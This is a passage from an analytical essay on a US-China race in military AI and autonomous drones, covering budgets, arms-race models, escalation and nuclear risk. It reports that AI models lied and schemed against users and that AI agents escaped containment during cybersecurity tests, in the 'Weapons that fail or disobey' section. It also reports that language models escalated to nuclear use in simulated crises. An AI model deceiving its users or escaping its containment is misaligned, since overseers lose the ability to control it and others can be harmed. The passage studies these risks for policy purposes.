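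Suppose both states have a fatigue rate of 0.5, a constant push of 10 and a reaction rate of 0.4. When each spends 100, the rival's spending adds 40, fatigue subtracts 50 and the push adds 10, so spending stays where it is. If the reaction rate rises only slightly, to 0.45, the rival's spending adds 45 and both budgets start to grow. They settle at 200, twice the original level, where the rival's spending adds 90, fatigue subtracts 100 and the push adds 10.

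The formula for that level is 10 ÷ (0.5 − k), where k is the reaction rate. At a reaction rate of 0.5, the formula has no answer, and spending rises by 10 every year without settling. Above 0.5, it rises by more each year. The table shows what each state would spend if both started from zero.

| Reaction rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 39 | 63 | 95 | 100 |
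| 0.45 | 44 | 79 | 155 | 200 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 100 | 300 | Never settles |
| 0.60 | 65 | 172 | 1,909 | Never settles |

After five years, the race with a rate of 0.5, which never settles, is only about a quarter bigger than the one that levels off at 100. An observer therefore could not tell from a few years of budgets which kind of race was under way.

States can react only to what they think a rival is doing. If each overestimates the other's spending by 25 per cent, a reaction rate of 0.4 has the same effect as one of 0.5, and a race that would have levelled off never does. In 1909, British ministers badly overestimated how many dreadnoughts Germany would have by 1912, even though dreadnoughts were enormous and took years to build. A worried government has much more room for error when estimating a rival's swarm software.

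An arms race can stay within limits even if only one rival reacts weakly. In Richardson's equations, spending settles as long as the product of the two states' fatigue rates (a × b) is larger than the product of their reaction rates (k × l). If one state reacts at a rate of 0.8 and the other at 0.2, with the same fatigue and push as before, the first state's spending settles at about 144 and the second's at about 78.

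Richardson had little evidence for the equations. They fitted the spending of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913 very well, but he had only four data points. Later studies of the Cold War often found that each superpower's budget followed its own previous budget more closely than it followed its rival's. The equations also miss improvements that cost very little, which might include an update that lets existing drones choose their own targets.

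### Action and reaction

The clearest American reaction to China was Replicator, the drone programme that delivered hundreds of weapons instead of several thousand. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes it as a strategic counter to China and attributes its failure partly to faulty drones, a lack of software for commanding different kinds of drones together, and the absence of a dedicated budget line. In late 2025, the Pentagon moved Replicator's work into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

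The group received $225.9 million for 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The Cipher Brief notes that the request is larger than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps.

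Chinese writers have been reacting to the United States too. Ditter finds that they want to speed up China's work on drones partly because they see American progress as a threat. PLA experts complained that China had fallen behind because it had scattered its research across too many organisations. In 2018, AVIC, a state-owned company and China's largest maker of military drones, published a plan to build an internationally competitive industry by 2025 and reach world-class technology by 2035. China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature released in March 2021, called for "intelligentized" weapons. A Communist Party news service said future wars would be "uncrewed and intelligent".

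The dates fit a pattern in which each country slowly responds to the other. Replicator cannot have caused a Chinese plan that came out two years earlier. But the plan could partly have been a response to earlier American drones such as the Reaper, which several large Chinese drones resemble, and Replicator could partly have been a response to what China built under the plan. However, China has worked on uncrewed aircraft since the early 1960s, when it began copying Soviet models, so some of this work would probably have gone ahead without any American programme.

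It is also hard to tell whether the United States and China are reacting to each other or to the wars both have been watching. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the command on 30 September 2026, he drew the lesson from Ukraine that a military needs a system built to adapt quickly more than it needs any particular drone. The PLA has also been studying Ukraine.

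Hegseth had told Congress in April that the United States had to be able to make swarms and defeat them "ahead of our adversary", according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026), though he again spoke of learning from Ukraine and the Iran war. U.S. Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Latin America, set up its own command for autonomous warfare that same month, according to its announcement, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Latin America is far from the Taiwan Strait, which suggests that American officers want these weapons for more than a war with China.

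Officials' statements are weak evidence of their motives, because someone asking for money has a reason to mention China and a diplomat may have a reason not to. A stronger test is whether one country's programme changes when the other's does. For example, if Congress refused most of the $54.6 billion and China's plans stayed the same, China's reaction rate would look low.

Chinese spending figures are too poor for such a test. Ditter cites a financial report on a Chinese drone maker that forecast a 67 per cent rise in China's annual spending on military drones, from 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023 to 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) by the end of the five-year plan in 2025. The forecasters assumed that China spent about the same share of its defence budget on military drones as the United States, roughly 0.4 per cent, so their figures cannot show whether China is keeping pace with the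 United States.

### What Congress has approved

The $54.6 billion is only a request. Each year, Congress normally passes one law that sets defence policy and another that provides the money. The policy law can authorise a programme but does not fund it. Stassis (2026) reports in *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote* that the House passed its version of the policy bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212.

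According to Defense One, only about $1 billion of the group's money was in the regular budget request. The other $53 billion or so depends on Congress passing a separate law through reconciliation, which requires a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Defense One sees an advantage in reconciliation because the group would have up to five years to commit the money. An office that handled $225.9 million in one year would have great trouble spending 240 times as much in the next.

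But Congress may never pass that law. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senators who write the spending bills doubted there would be another reconciliation bill for defence. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in late October that the new command's start-up money also depended on a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt.

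In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted a regular spending bill for 2027. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the group. If this is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would have about $4 billion, roughly 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. By early December, Congress had apparently not enacted any 2027 funding for the group.

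The committee preferred smaller regular sums. It argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady funding increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Replicator's history supports this, since officials had to keep moving money from other programmes to pay for it.

The Autonomous Warfare Command needs legislation too. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The Pentagon has not waited for the law, and Vincent reports that its officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not act, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers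 he already has. The command could therefore open in October 2027 with a general, a staff and new career paths for robotics specialists, even if most of the money never arrives.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre told Rodriguez that the competition between the United States and China over military AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, which requires defence spending to rise above normal levels because two countries are competing. He cited a Bloomberg estimate from a couple of years earlier that AI accounted for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. Bloomberg worked this out from budget documents because the Pentagon had no good figure of its own. Scharre concluded that AI was not a priority, whatever senior officials said, and that the real priority was the F-35 fighter.

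The 2027 request makes this harder to maintain. The group's $54.6 billion would be about 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon wants, but that share is not directly comparable with Bloomberg's 1 per cent, because the money covers drones, including some that people fly by remote control, and leaves out much of the AI that the Pentagon uses in headquarters. DefenseScoop reports a separate request of $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect the armed services' sensors and commanders. The two requests may overlap, but if they do not, they add up to about 7.5 per cent of the total.

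| What is counted | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and anti-drone weapons, 2026 request | $16.5 billion | About 1.6% |
| Drones and anti-drone weapons, 2027 request | $74.6 billion | 5.0% |
| Autonomous warfare group, 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |
| AI and command networks, 2027 request | $58.5 billion | 3.9% |
| Autonomous warfare group, regular 2027 request only | About $1 billion | 0.1% |
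| Drones and anti-drone weapons, Senate committee's draft for 2027 | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

The bottom two rows support Scharre's remark about the Pentagon's real priority. The Senate committee's draft gives the F-35 about $14 billion for purchases and development, more than twice what its summary lists for drones and counter-drone defences. It also adds 25 F-35s to the regular budget for about $4.1 billion, compared with the extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If Congress passes something like this draft and no reconciliation bill, the remark will still be accurate. If it approves the full request, the group alone will get almost four times as much as the draft gives the F-35.

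A share of the budget is also an imperfect measure of how hard a country is racing. Many of the scientists who started the Manhattan Project believed they were in a desperate race with Germany to build an atomic bomb, yet the project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the Second World War. Software is cheap, and planners want cheap drones so that they can have many of them without spending more. An arms race in autonomous weapons might therefore take up only a small share of a budget.

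The evidence from total defence spending is equally mixed. Bloomberg Government calculates that the full 2027 request is 42 per cent larger than the 2026 budget, which would be well above normal growth. The Senate committee calls its draft the largest regular defence budget in American history after adjusting for inflation, but notes that it amounts to only 3.22 per cent of national income, far below the Cold War average. Most of this money would go to missiles, ships, aircraft and salaries, so even a large increase would be weak evidence of an arms race in autonomous weapons.

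Scharre prefers to call the contest an "adoption competition". Both countries have access to roughly the same AI, he argues, so the advantage will go to whichever military reorganises to use it well. Replicator is mixed evidence for this, because it suffered from faulty drones and missing software as well as the Pentagon's slow purchasing. An adoption competition can also involve action and reaction. A new command with its own career paths is an attempt to adopt autonomous weapons faster, and the PLA could decide it needs one too.

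Scharre himself worries about an "arms race in speed", in which each military hands more decisions to machines because its rival is doing so, even if neither is comfortable with it. He compares it to high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react within milliseconds. This is consistent with his objection, because a race in speed need not involve much spending. A military that stops requiring a person to approve attacks may even save money, and its budget would not reveal the change.

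Scharre was probably right about spending when he spoke in October 2025, and the money Congress has provided since then does not prove him wrong. The United States has asked for an increase that would meet half of the definition of an arms race. The other half is a matching Chinese response, which would be hard to detect in the available spending figures. Ukraine also seems to have influenced the American plans at least as much as China has.

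### Who benefits from talk of a race?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that talk of an AI race persists because it serves technology companies, which want fewer rules, and politicians, who like a simple story. In 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House passed the ban, but it did not become law.

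Abiri writes about AI regulation, but talk of a race has influenced weapons budgets before. In 1909, the British government was divided over whether to build four dreadnoughts or six. Newspapers and opposition politicians campaigned for more with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait," and Britain ordered eight.

Companies that make autonomous weapons have an interest in a similar outcome now. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law-firm blog, told military contractors in May that a permanent command for autonomous warfare would create sustained demand for their products. In September, Hegseth announced a project to study the future of warfare and identify the technology that US forces will need. One of its directors is Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril. China's drone makers also gain from such talk, as do PLA researchers whose budgets depend on how far China seems to lag behind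 the United States.

Anduril would benefit from American fear of Chinese swarms whether or not the swarms worked, so its interest is a reason to check warnings about them rather than to dismiss them. Crewed aircraft also have manufacturers and supporters in Congress, so domestic politics does not always favour autonomous weapons, as the Senate committee's extra F-35s show.

In Richardson's terms, a domestic lobby usually adds to the constant push. If the push in the earlier example rose from 10 to 20, spending would settle at 200 instead of 100, the same doubling that came from a higher reaction rate. But a larger push alone cannot turn a race that levels off into one that keeps escalating. Race talk becomes more dangerous if it makes each side respond more strongly to the other. It can also influence the rival directly. According to Ditter, PLA researchers study American defence publications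 closely, so Chinese planners may take a warning meant to win money from Congress as evidence of what the United States intends to do.

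## Could these concepts make war between great powers more likely or worse?

Arms races are expensive, but the greater worry is that they end in war. Political scientists have argued for decades about how often they do.

### Arms races as a cause of war

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers. Twenty-eight of them had followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars. Only three of the other 71 did. But Wallace counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars accounted for most of the wars in his count. Paul Diehl redid the count in 1983 with a different definition of an arms race. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and ten of the 13 wars did not follow one.

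Rivalry makes these counts hard to interpret, because rivals are more likely than other states both to race and to fight. Suppose 20 of 100 disputes between rivals lead to war, as do two of 100 disputes between other states. Suppose also that races have no effect on whether a dispute leads to war, but come before 80 of the rivals' disputes and none of the others. War would still follow 16 of the 80 disputes with a race (20 per cent) and only six of the 120 without one (5 per cent), so races would look four times as dangerous.

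Diehl returned to the problem with Toby Rider and Michael Findley in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), which takes rivalry into account. Kempkey and colleagues cite it for the finding that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, such as the one between the United States and China, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. Still, an arms race between rivals can be a sign of a coming war rather than its cause. Germany rearmed in the 1930s because Hitler meant to fight. Arms races between rivals also don't always end in war, as the United States and the Soviet Union raced for forty years without fighting each other directly.

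In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues assessed whether smaller wars, such as the one in Ukraine, make a great-power war more likely. They think it close to certain that these wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and likely that they intensify racing. They call the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest", and are more confident that the risk rises than about how much. Some of the buying may be ordinary modernisation, and some races end in stable deterrence. Their assessment excludes racing largely unrelated to smaller wars, such as direct competition over Taiwan, so the total effect could be larger.

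To assess whether autonomous weapons would add dangers of their own, analysts have to examine each proposed path to war step by step, because statistics about battleships and tanks can't show this.

### When machines react to machines

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company's computer program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a US share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. Then the futures exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds, buyers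 came back, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

That is the regulators' account of the "flash crash". Prosecutors later partly blamed a London trader who had placed large orders he did not intend to have filled. In both accounts, the programs followed their owners' instructions.

Armed drones could get into a similar loop near a disputed reef. One side's drones might be programmed to move towards any rival that comes within five kilometres, and the other side's to switch on their targeting radars when anything moves towards them. The first side's drones would then shoot, because their software treats a targeting radar as preparation to fire. Each rule would probably seem sensible to the people who wrote it, but nobody could test the two sets of rules together because both sides would keep them secret.

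Such an accident could be very unlikely in any one encounter but likely over many. If the two sides' drones met 10,000 times a year, and one encounter in 100,000 ended in a mistaken shooting, the chance of at least one such shooting would be about 10 per cent in a year and 63 per cent over ten years.

Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, “war”* that automated self-defence could in effect start a war without any government deciding to, for example through clashes between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles or automatic responses to cyberattacks. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND report that the speed of autonomous systems in their war game led to inadvertent escalation, with the conflict growing beyond what either side intended. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one game whose designers were looking for effects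 of this kind.

In one respect, the comparison with the flash crash overstates how easily war could escalate at machine speed. A sell order arrives almost instantly and can be repeated almost for free, while a drone flying at 900 km/h needs ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres and is destroyed when it explodes. A loop of automated escalation is therefore most plausible between forces that are already close together, and in cyber operations or jamming, where distance hardly matters.

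In another respect, the comparison understates the danger, because no one has the power to pause two rival forces or undo the sinking of a ship. In the market, the exchange could pause trading for everyone, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

The best objection is that a fight between drones is not yet a war. In March 2023, a Russian fighter damaged an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The United States protested and continued its drone flights. After a drone clash at a reef, governments would usually have hours to decide whether to send more forces. They would have less time if crewed ships were within the drones' reach, or if each thought the side that struck next would win.

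### The pressure to strike first

A government that doesn't want a war may still attack if it thinks one is coming and that waiting would be too damaging. Suppose it would lose 100 units if it were hit first, 40 if it struck first, and nothing if peace held. It would then expect to lose less by attacking if it thought the chance of a rival's attack was above 40 per cent. If it spread out its aircraft and hardened its bases, so that being hit first meant losing only 50, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Its rival can make the same calculation, and each knows that the other is making it.

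So it matters whether autonomous weapons favour the attacker, and specialists disagree. Jensen expects swarms to make offensives viable again, but cheap drones in Ukraine have mostly helped defenders on the ground. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, suggests how both could be true. In its models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, when both sides invest more in the same kind of fighting, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

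In a cyberattack on a program with ten flaws, the attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses.

| Chance that each side finds any one flaw | Chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 10% |

The attacker does best when both sides are moderately good at finding flaws. If both search badly, the attacker rarely finds any, and if both search very well, the defender has usually repaired whatever the attacker finds. Similarly, on land, adding troops to both sides of a thinly held front at first gives the attacker enough strength to exploit the gaps, and later gives the defender enough people to close them.

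If drones work the same way, whether they favour attack depends on how many there are. If each side has a few hundred long-range drones, an attacker could send them all at one undefended fuel depot, but if each has hundreds of thousands, the defender could keep interceptors at every depot. Ukraine, with its millions of drones, may be near the level that favours the defender. The United States and China may be nearer the middle of the range in the western Pacific, because so few of their drones can cross it. A build-up there could increase the danger before reducing it.

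This extends the argument and is not a finding. Its weakness is that the models assume both sides grow together. If China built ten times as many drones as its opponents, or if American interceptors arrived five years late, one side could keep the advantage. Aircraft parked on a handful of known airfields would also still be tempting targets for a first strike, whether or not anyone had a swarm.

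Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can also matter more than which one actually does. In 1914, many European generals thought the side that attacked first would win quickly, although machine guns and barbed wire gave the defender a large advantage. Their mobilisation timetables left diplomats very little time. Enthusiastic claims about swarms could do similar damage even if swarms performed disappointingly in combat.

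### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that a government loses less political support for going to war when it risks fewer of its own soldiers. This would reduce protest at home against a war of aggression on a much weaker country. The weaker country, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination instead. The researchers also expect more small clashes between equally powerful countries, any of which could grow.

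Their argument gets stronger as the weapons improve, even if better software also reduces harm to civilians. A country that lost a quarter as many soldiers in each war but fought five times as often would lose more soldiers in total.

Recent history provides some support for this. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that the legal limit on undeclared wars did not apply, partly because no American ground troops were involved and Libyan forces could hardly shoot back. Most of the aircraft over Libya had pilots, so distance and air superiority made the bombing politically easier even without autonomy.

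The absence of a crew may also make a clash easier to stop. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. In war games and surveys reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg found that participants escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. He also accepts that governments may be more willing to send drones in the first place. The result could be more incidents, each less likely to become a war, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

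The argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues is much weaker for a full war between great powers. An American president considering a war over Taiwan would have to expect the loss of ships carrying thousands of sailors, missile attacks on bases, a collapse in trade and some chance of nuclear war. Saving a few hundred pilots would hardly change that decision. Russia has used millions of drones in Ukraine, and its war there has still been bloody. The political risk to leaders could fall most for a limited move, such as a blockade by uncrewed ships and aircraft, which they might start because the risk looked small.

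### Could the weapons themselves cause a catastrophe?

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) think it unlikely that swarms alone could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world in the near term, partly because the world does not make enough suitable drones. They cite a 2019 forecast that countries would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over ten years.

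That part of their argument is weaker now, since Russia alone made 1.5 million drones in a year, by Putin's count. But most of these are small and fly only a few tens of kilometres, so an army would first have to get them close to a city. Defenders would also adapt during a long attack. Maas and colleagues give a sounder reason, which is that the great powers already own far more destructive weapons. Maas and colleagues therefore see a much greater risk that military AI could make nuclear war more likely.

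### Threats to nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping some weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Most of them are on submarines or mobile launchers. Software that combined sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals might one day find enough of them to make a first strike tempting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists this among the ways competition over very advanced AI could lead to war.

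James Fearon, a political scientist whom they cite, replies that countermeasures could defeat such a search even if a superintelligent AI ran it. Geist and Blumenthal's work on decoys lends support to his view. A hidden force also needs only a few surviving weapons to deter an attack. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and its rival can find and destroy 95 per cent of them, five remain, and each may carry a weapon that could destroy a city.

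Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". This seems right, especially for China, which has far fewer warheads than the United States. A government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike can build more of them. It can also keep them ready to fire or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, but both of these options leave less time to discover a mistake.

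A conventional war could unintentionally threaten nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the launch trucks look alike. Because the conventional version can reach the American bases on Guam, US commanders would have a strong reason to hunt it. A drone swarm ordered to destroy every DF-26 launcher could not distinguish nuclear missiles from conventional ones. If it destroyed several nuclear missiles, leaders in Beijing might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. Crewed bombers could make the same mistake, but a swarm could repeat it many times in an afternoon, before anyone had checked the result of the first strike.

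Attacks on satellites and networks carry a similar danger. Both militaries plan to cut the links between an opponent's sensors, headquarters and weapons. Some of those links may also carry warnings of nuclear attack. An officer whose command post lost them would have to guess whether this was part of the conventional war or the start of a nuclear attack.

False warnings are common. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week, all of which people dismissed. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a report of five incoming American missiles and judged it false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more. At the American rate of 1977 to 1984, software that removed 99 per cent of false alarms would leave one or two a year. That would be a great improvement,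 but the remaining alarms would look the most convincing, and officers would have less practice in doubting them.

Haste can also weaken safeguards, with or without AI. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force hurried to put new missiles on alert in Montana, and for a time a single crew could have launched them without authorization.

Most nuclear powers seem to see the danger of letting a machine decide to launch. Seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. But the Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", that automated part of the process in case an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to do the same. A promise about the final decision also does not cover the software that produces the warning that people would act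 on.

### Weapons that fail or disobey

In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot over Iraq. People supervised the batteries, but they had little time and trusted the system.

Deploying many identical drones changes this risk, because one fault can affect them all. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, a commander can expect about ten mistakes and plan for them. If each mission instead carries a 1 per cent chance that a shared fault makes every drone attack the wrong target, the average is the same, but about one mission in 100 produces 1,000 mistakes and the rest produce none. A few dozen tests would probably not reveal such a fault, and an enemy that discovered it could trigger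 it deliberately.

AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, could also act in ways their commanders did not intend. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) warns that general-purpose models fail in novel ways, can be hacked and manipulated, and have lied and schemed against their users in demonstrations. According to CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum, four leading American AI companies disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment while being tested on cybersecurity tasks. An agent that escaped its assigned network during a real cyber operation could damage a system its commander had ordered it to leave alone.

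This concern applies much less to the small recognition programs inside most drones. These programs do not carry out plans, and when they fail, the drone usually misses or crashes. Commanders also have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might attack their own troops.

Even a bad accident need not lead to war. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles into the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The two countries were on fairly good terms at the time, and the United States accepted Iraq's explanation that it was a mistake. But if a Chinese drone killed 37 American sailors during a crisis over Taiwan, China might know that its software had failed but be unable to prove it without revealing how the software worked.

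### Language models in simulated crises

Headquarters already use language models to sort intelligence and rank targets, and Erskine and Miller expect such systems to influence decisions about whether to go to war. Researchers have therefore been testing what models do in simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, copies of the same language model controlled eight imaginary nations. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Some runs began quietly, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models and ran each combination of model and scenario ten times.

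None of the models reduced tensions significantly over the two weeks, and all of them built up their armed forces, even in the quiet scenario. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models safer and more helpful chose them about 7 per cent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

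Rivera and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Their main measure of escalation also depends on the weights they chose. A nuclear attack scores 60 and an act of military posturing scores 4, so 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. They tried other weights too, and the counts of nuclear attacks don't depend on the weights. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

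*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

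GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war. Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in one, but both times the simulation had randomly replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and some features pushed the models towards escalation. The games had winners, losing territory could mean losing the game, and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenario's story.

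In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less escalation. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

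GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference cannot come only from the choice of models. Part of it arises because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. The two players in Payne's games made an average of about 31 choices between them per game. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear use. The remaining gap, between 47 and 95 per cent, probably exists because a long contest builds up pressure that a single multiple-choice question does not.

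Neither study had people play the same scenarios for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) did, giving six models the same briefings and choices as American graduate students in four simulated crises, over Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and a wildfire. In the three that ran for two rounds, both students and models took more severe actions in the second. So people can also escalate as a game goes on. The best-matching models agreed with the students on a little over half of the decisions in the first round, but no model did so on more than a third in the second. However, graduate students may not decide as presidents would, and the second round included only 45 decisions.

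None of this shows how likely a model is to help start a real war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not claim that models behave like human leaders or states. A simulation can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike under certain instructions, and which changes to the instructions matter, but not how often such instructions would occur or whether the officer reading the advice would follow it. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

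The most useful finding for a headquarters may be that a model's answer can change when the same question is repeated. In the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked such a question once would receive a fluent, reasoned recommendation, with no sign that the model might have given the opposite answer a minute later.

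## What has limited the race so far, and what could?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The ordinary laws of war still apply, so a commander may not aim a drone at civilians. Armed forces have set most of the other current limits themselves and could drop them.

### The Pentagon's own rules

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons and requires three senior officials to approve most of them before formal development begins. Officials at the same level must approve them again before troops receive them. Developers must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test again after changes. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request new instructions.

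None of this forbids any type of autonomous weapon, including those that target people. Weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under a person's supervision are exempt from the senior review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need, and cyber weapons fall outside the directive. The Pentagon does not routinely publish the results of these reviews, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have ever refused a weapon. The testing requirement has probably weakened, since the Pentagon made deep cuts to its testing office in 2025.

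Some in Congress doubt that the directive can govern large swarms. Its reviews suit a missile, which officials can examine as one product. A swarm might combine ten types of drone from different makers. There are 1,013 possible combinations of two or more types, and testing each for one day would take almost three years, while the software might change every few weeks. Testers would pick the most likely combinations, but a swarm that loses drones in combat could be left with a combination they had not tested.

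The Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of rules on the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and AI, according to Horowitz and Kahn's Council on Foreign Relations article. They think few people in the debate understand how much autonomy weapons already have. Even if they are right, a law would be harder to undo than a directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite without a vote.

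### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections or define control. They could probably agree because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision anyway. The statement may still help a little, because an official who wanted to automate a launch order would now be proposing to break a president's commitment.

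The UN General Assembly has voted several times on autonomous weapons. Its resolutions are not binding, but they show where governments stand. The first, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. In December 2025, a resolution that looked ahead to negotiations passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, reports similar support in another vote in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

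| | December 2023 | December 2025 | Usual argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Existing law is enough, with non-binding guidance on how to apply it |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Ban a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons |
| Russia | Against | Against | Existing law is enough |

The Chinese position on autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. China has described unacceptable weapons as lethal, able to operate entirely without human intervention, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover only indiscriminate weapons, which are already illegal, and a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

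### The talks in Geneva

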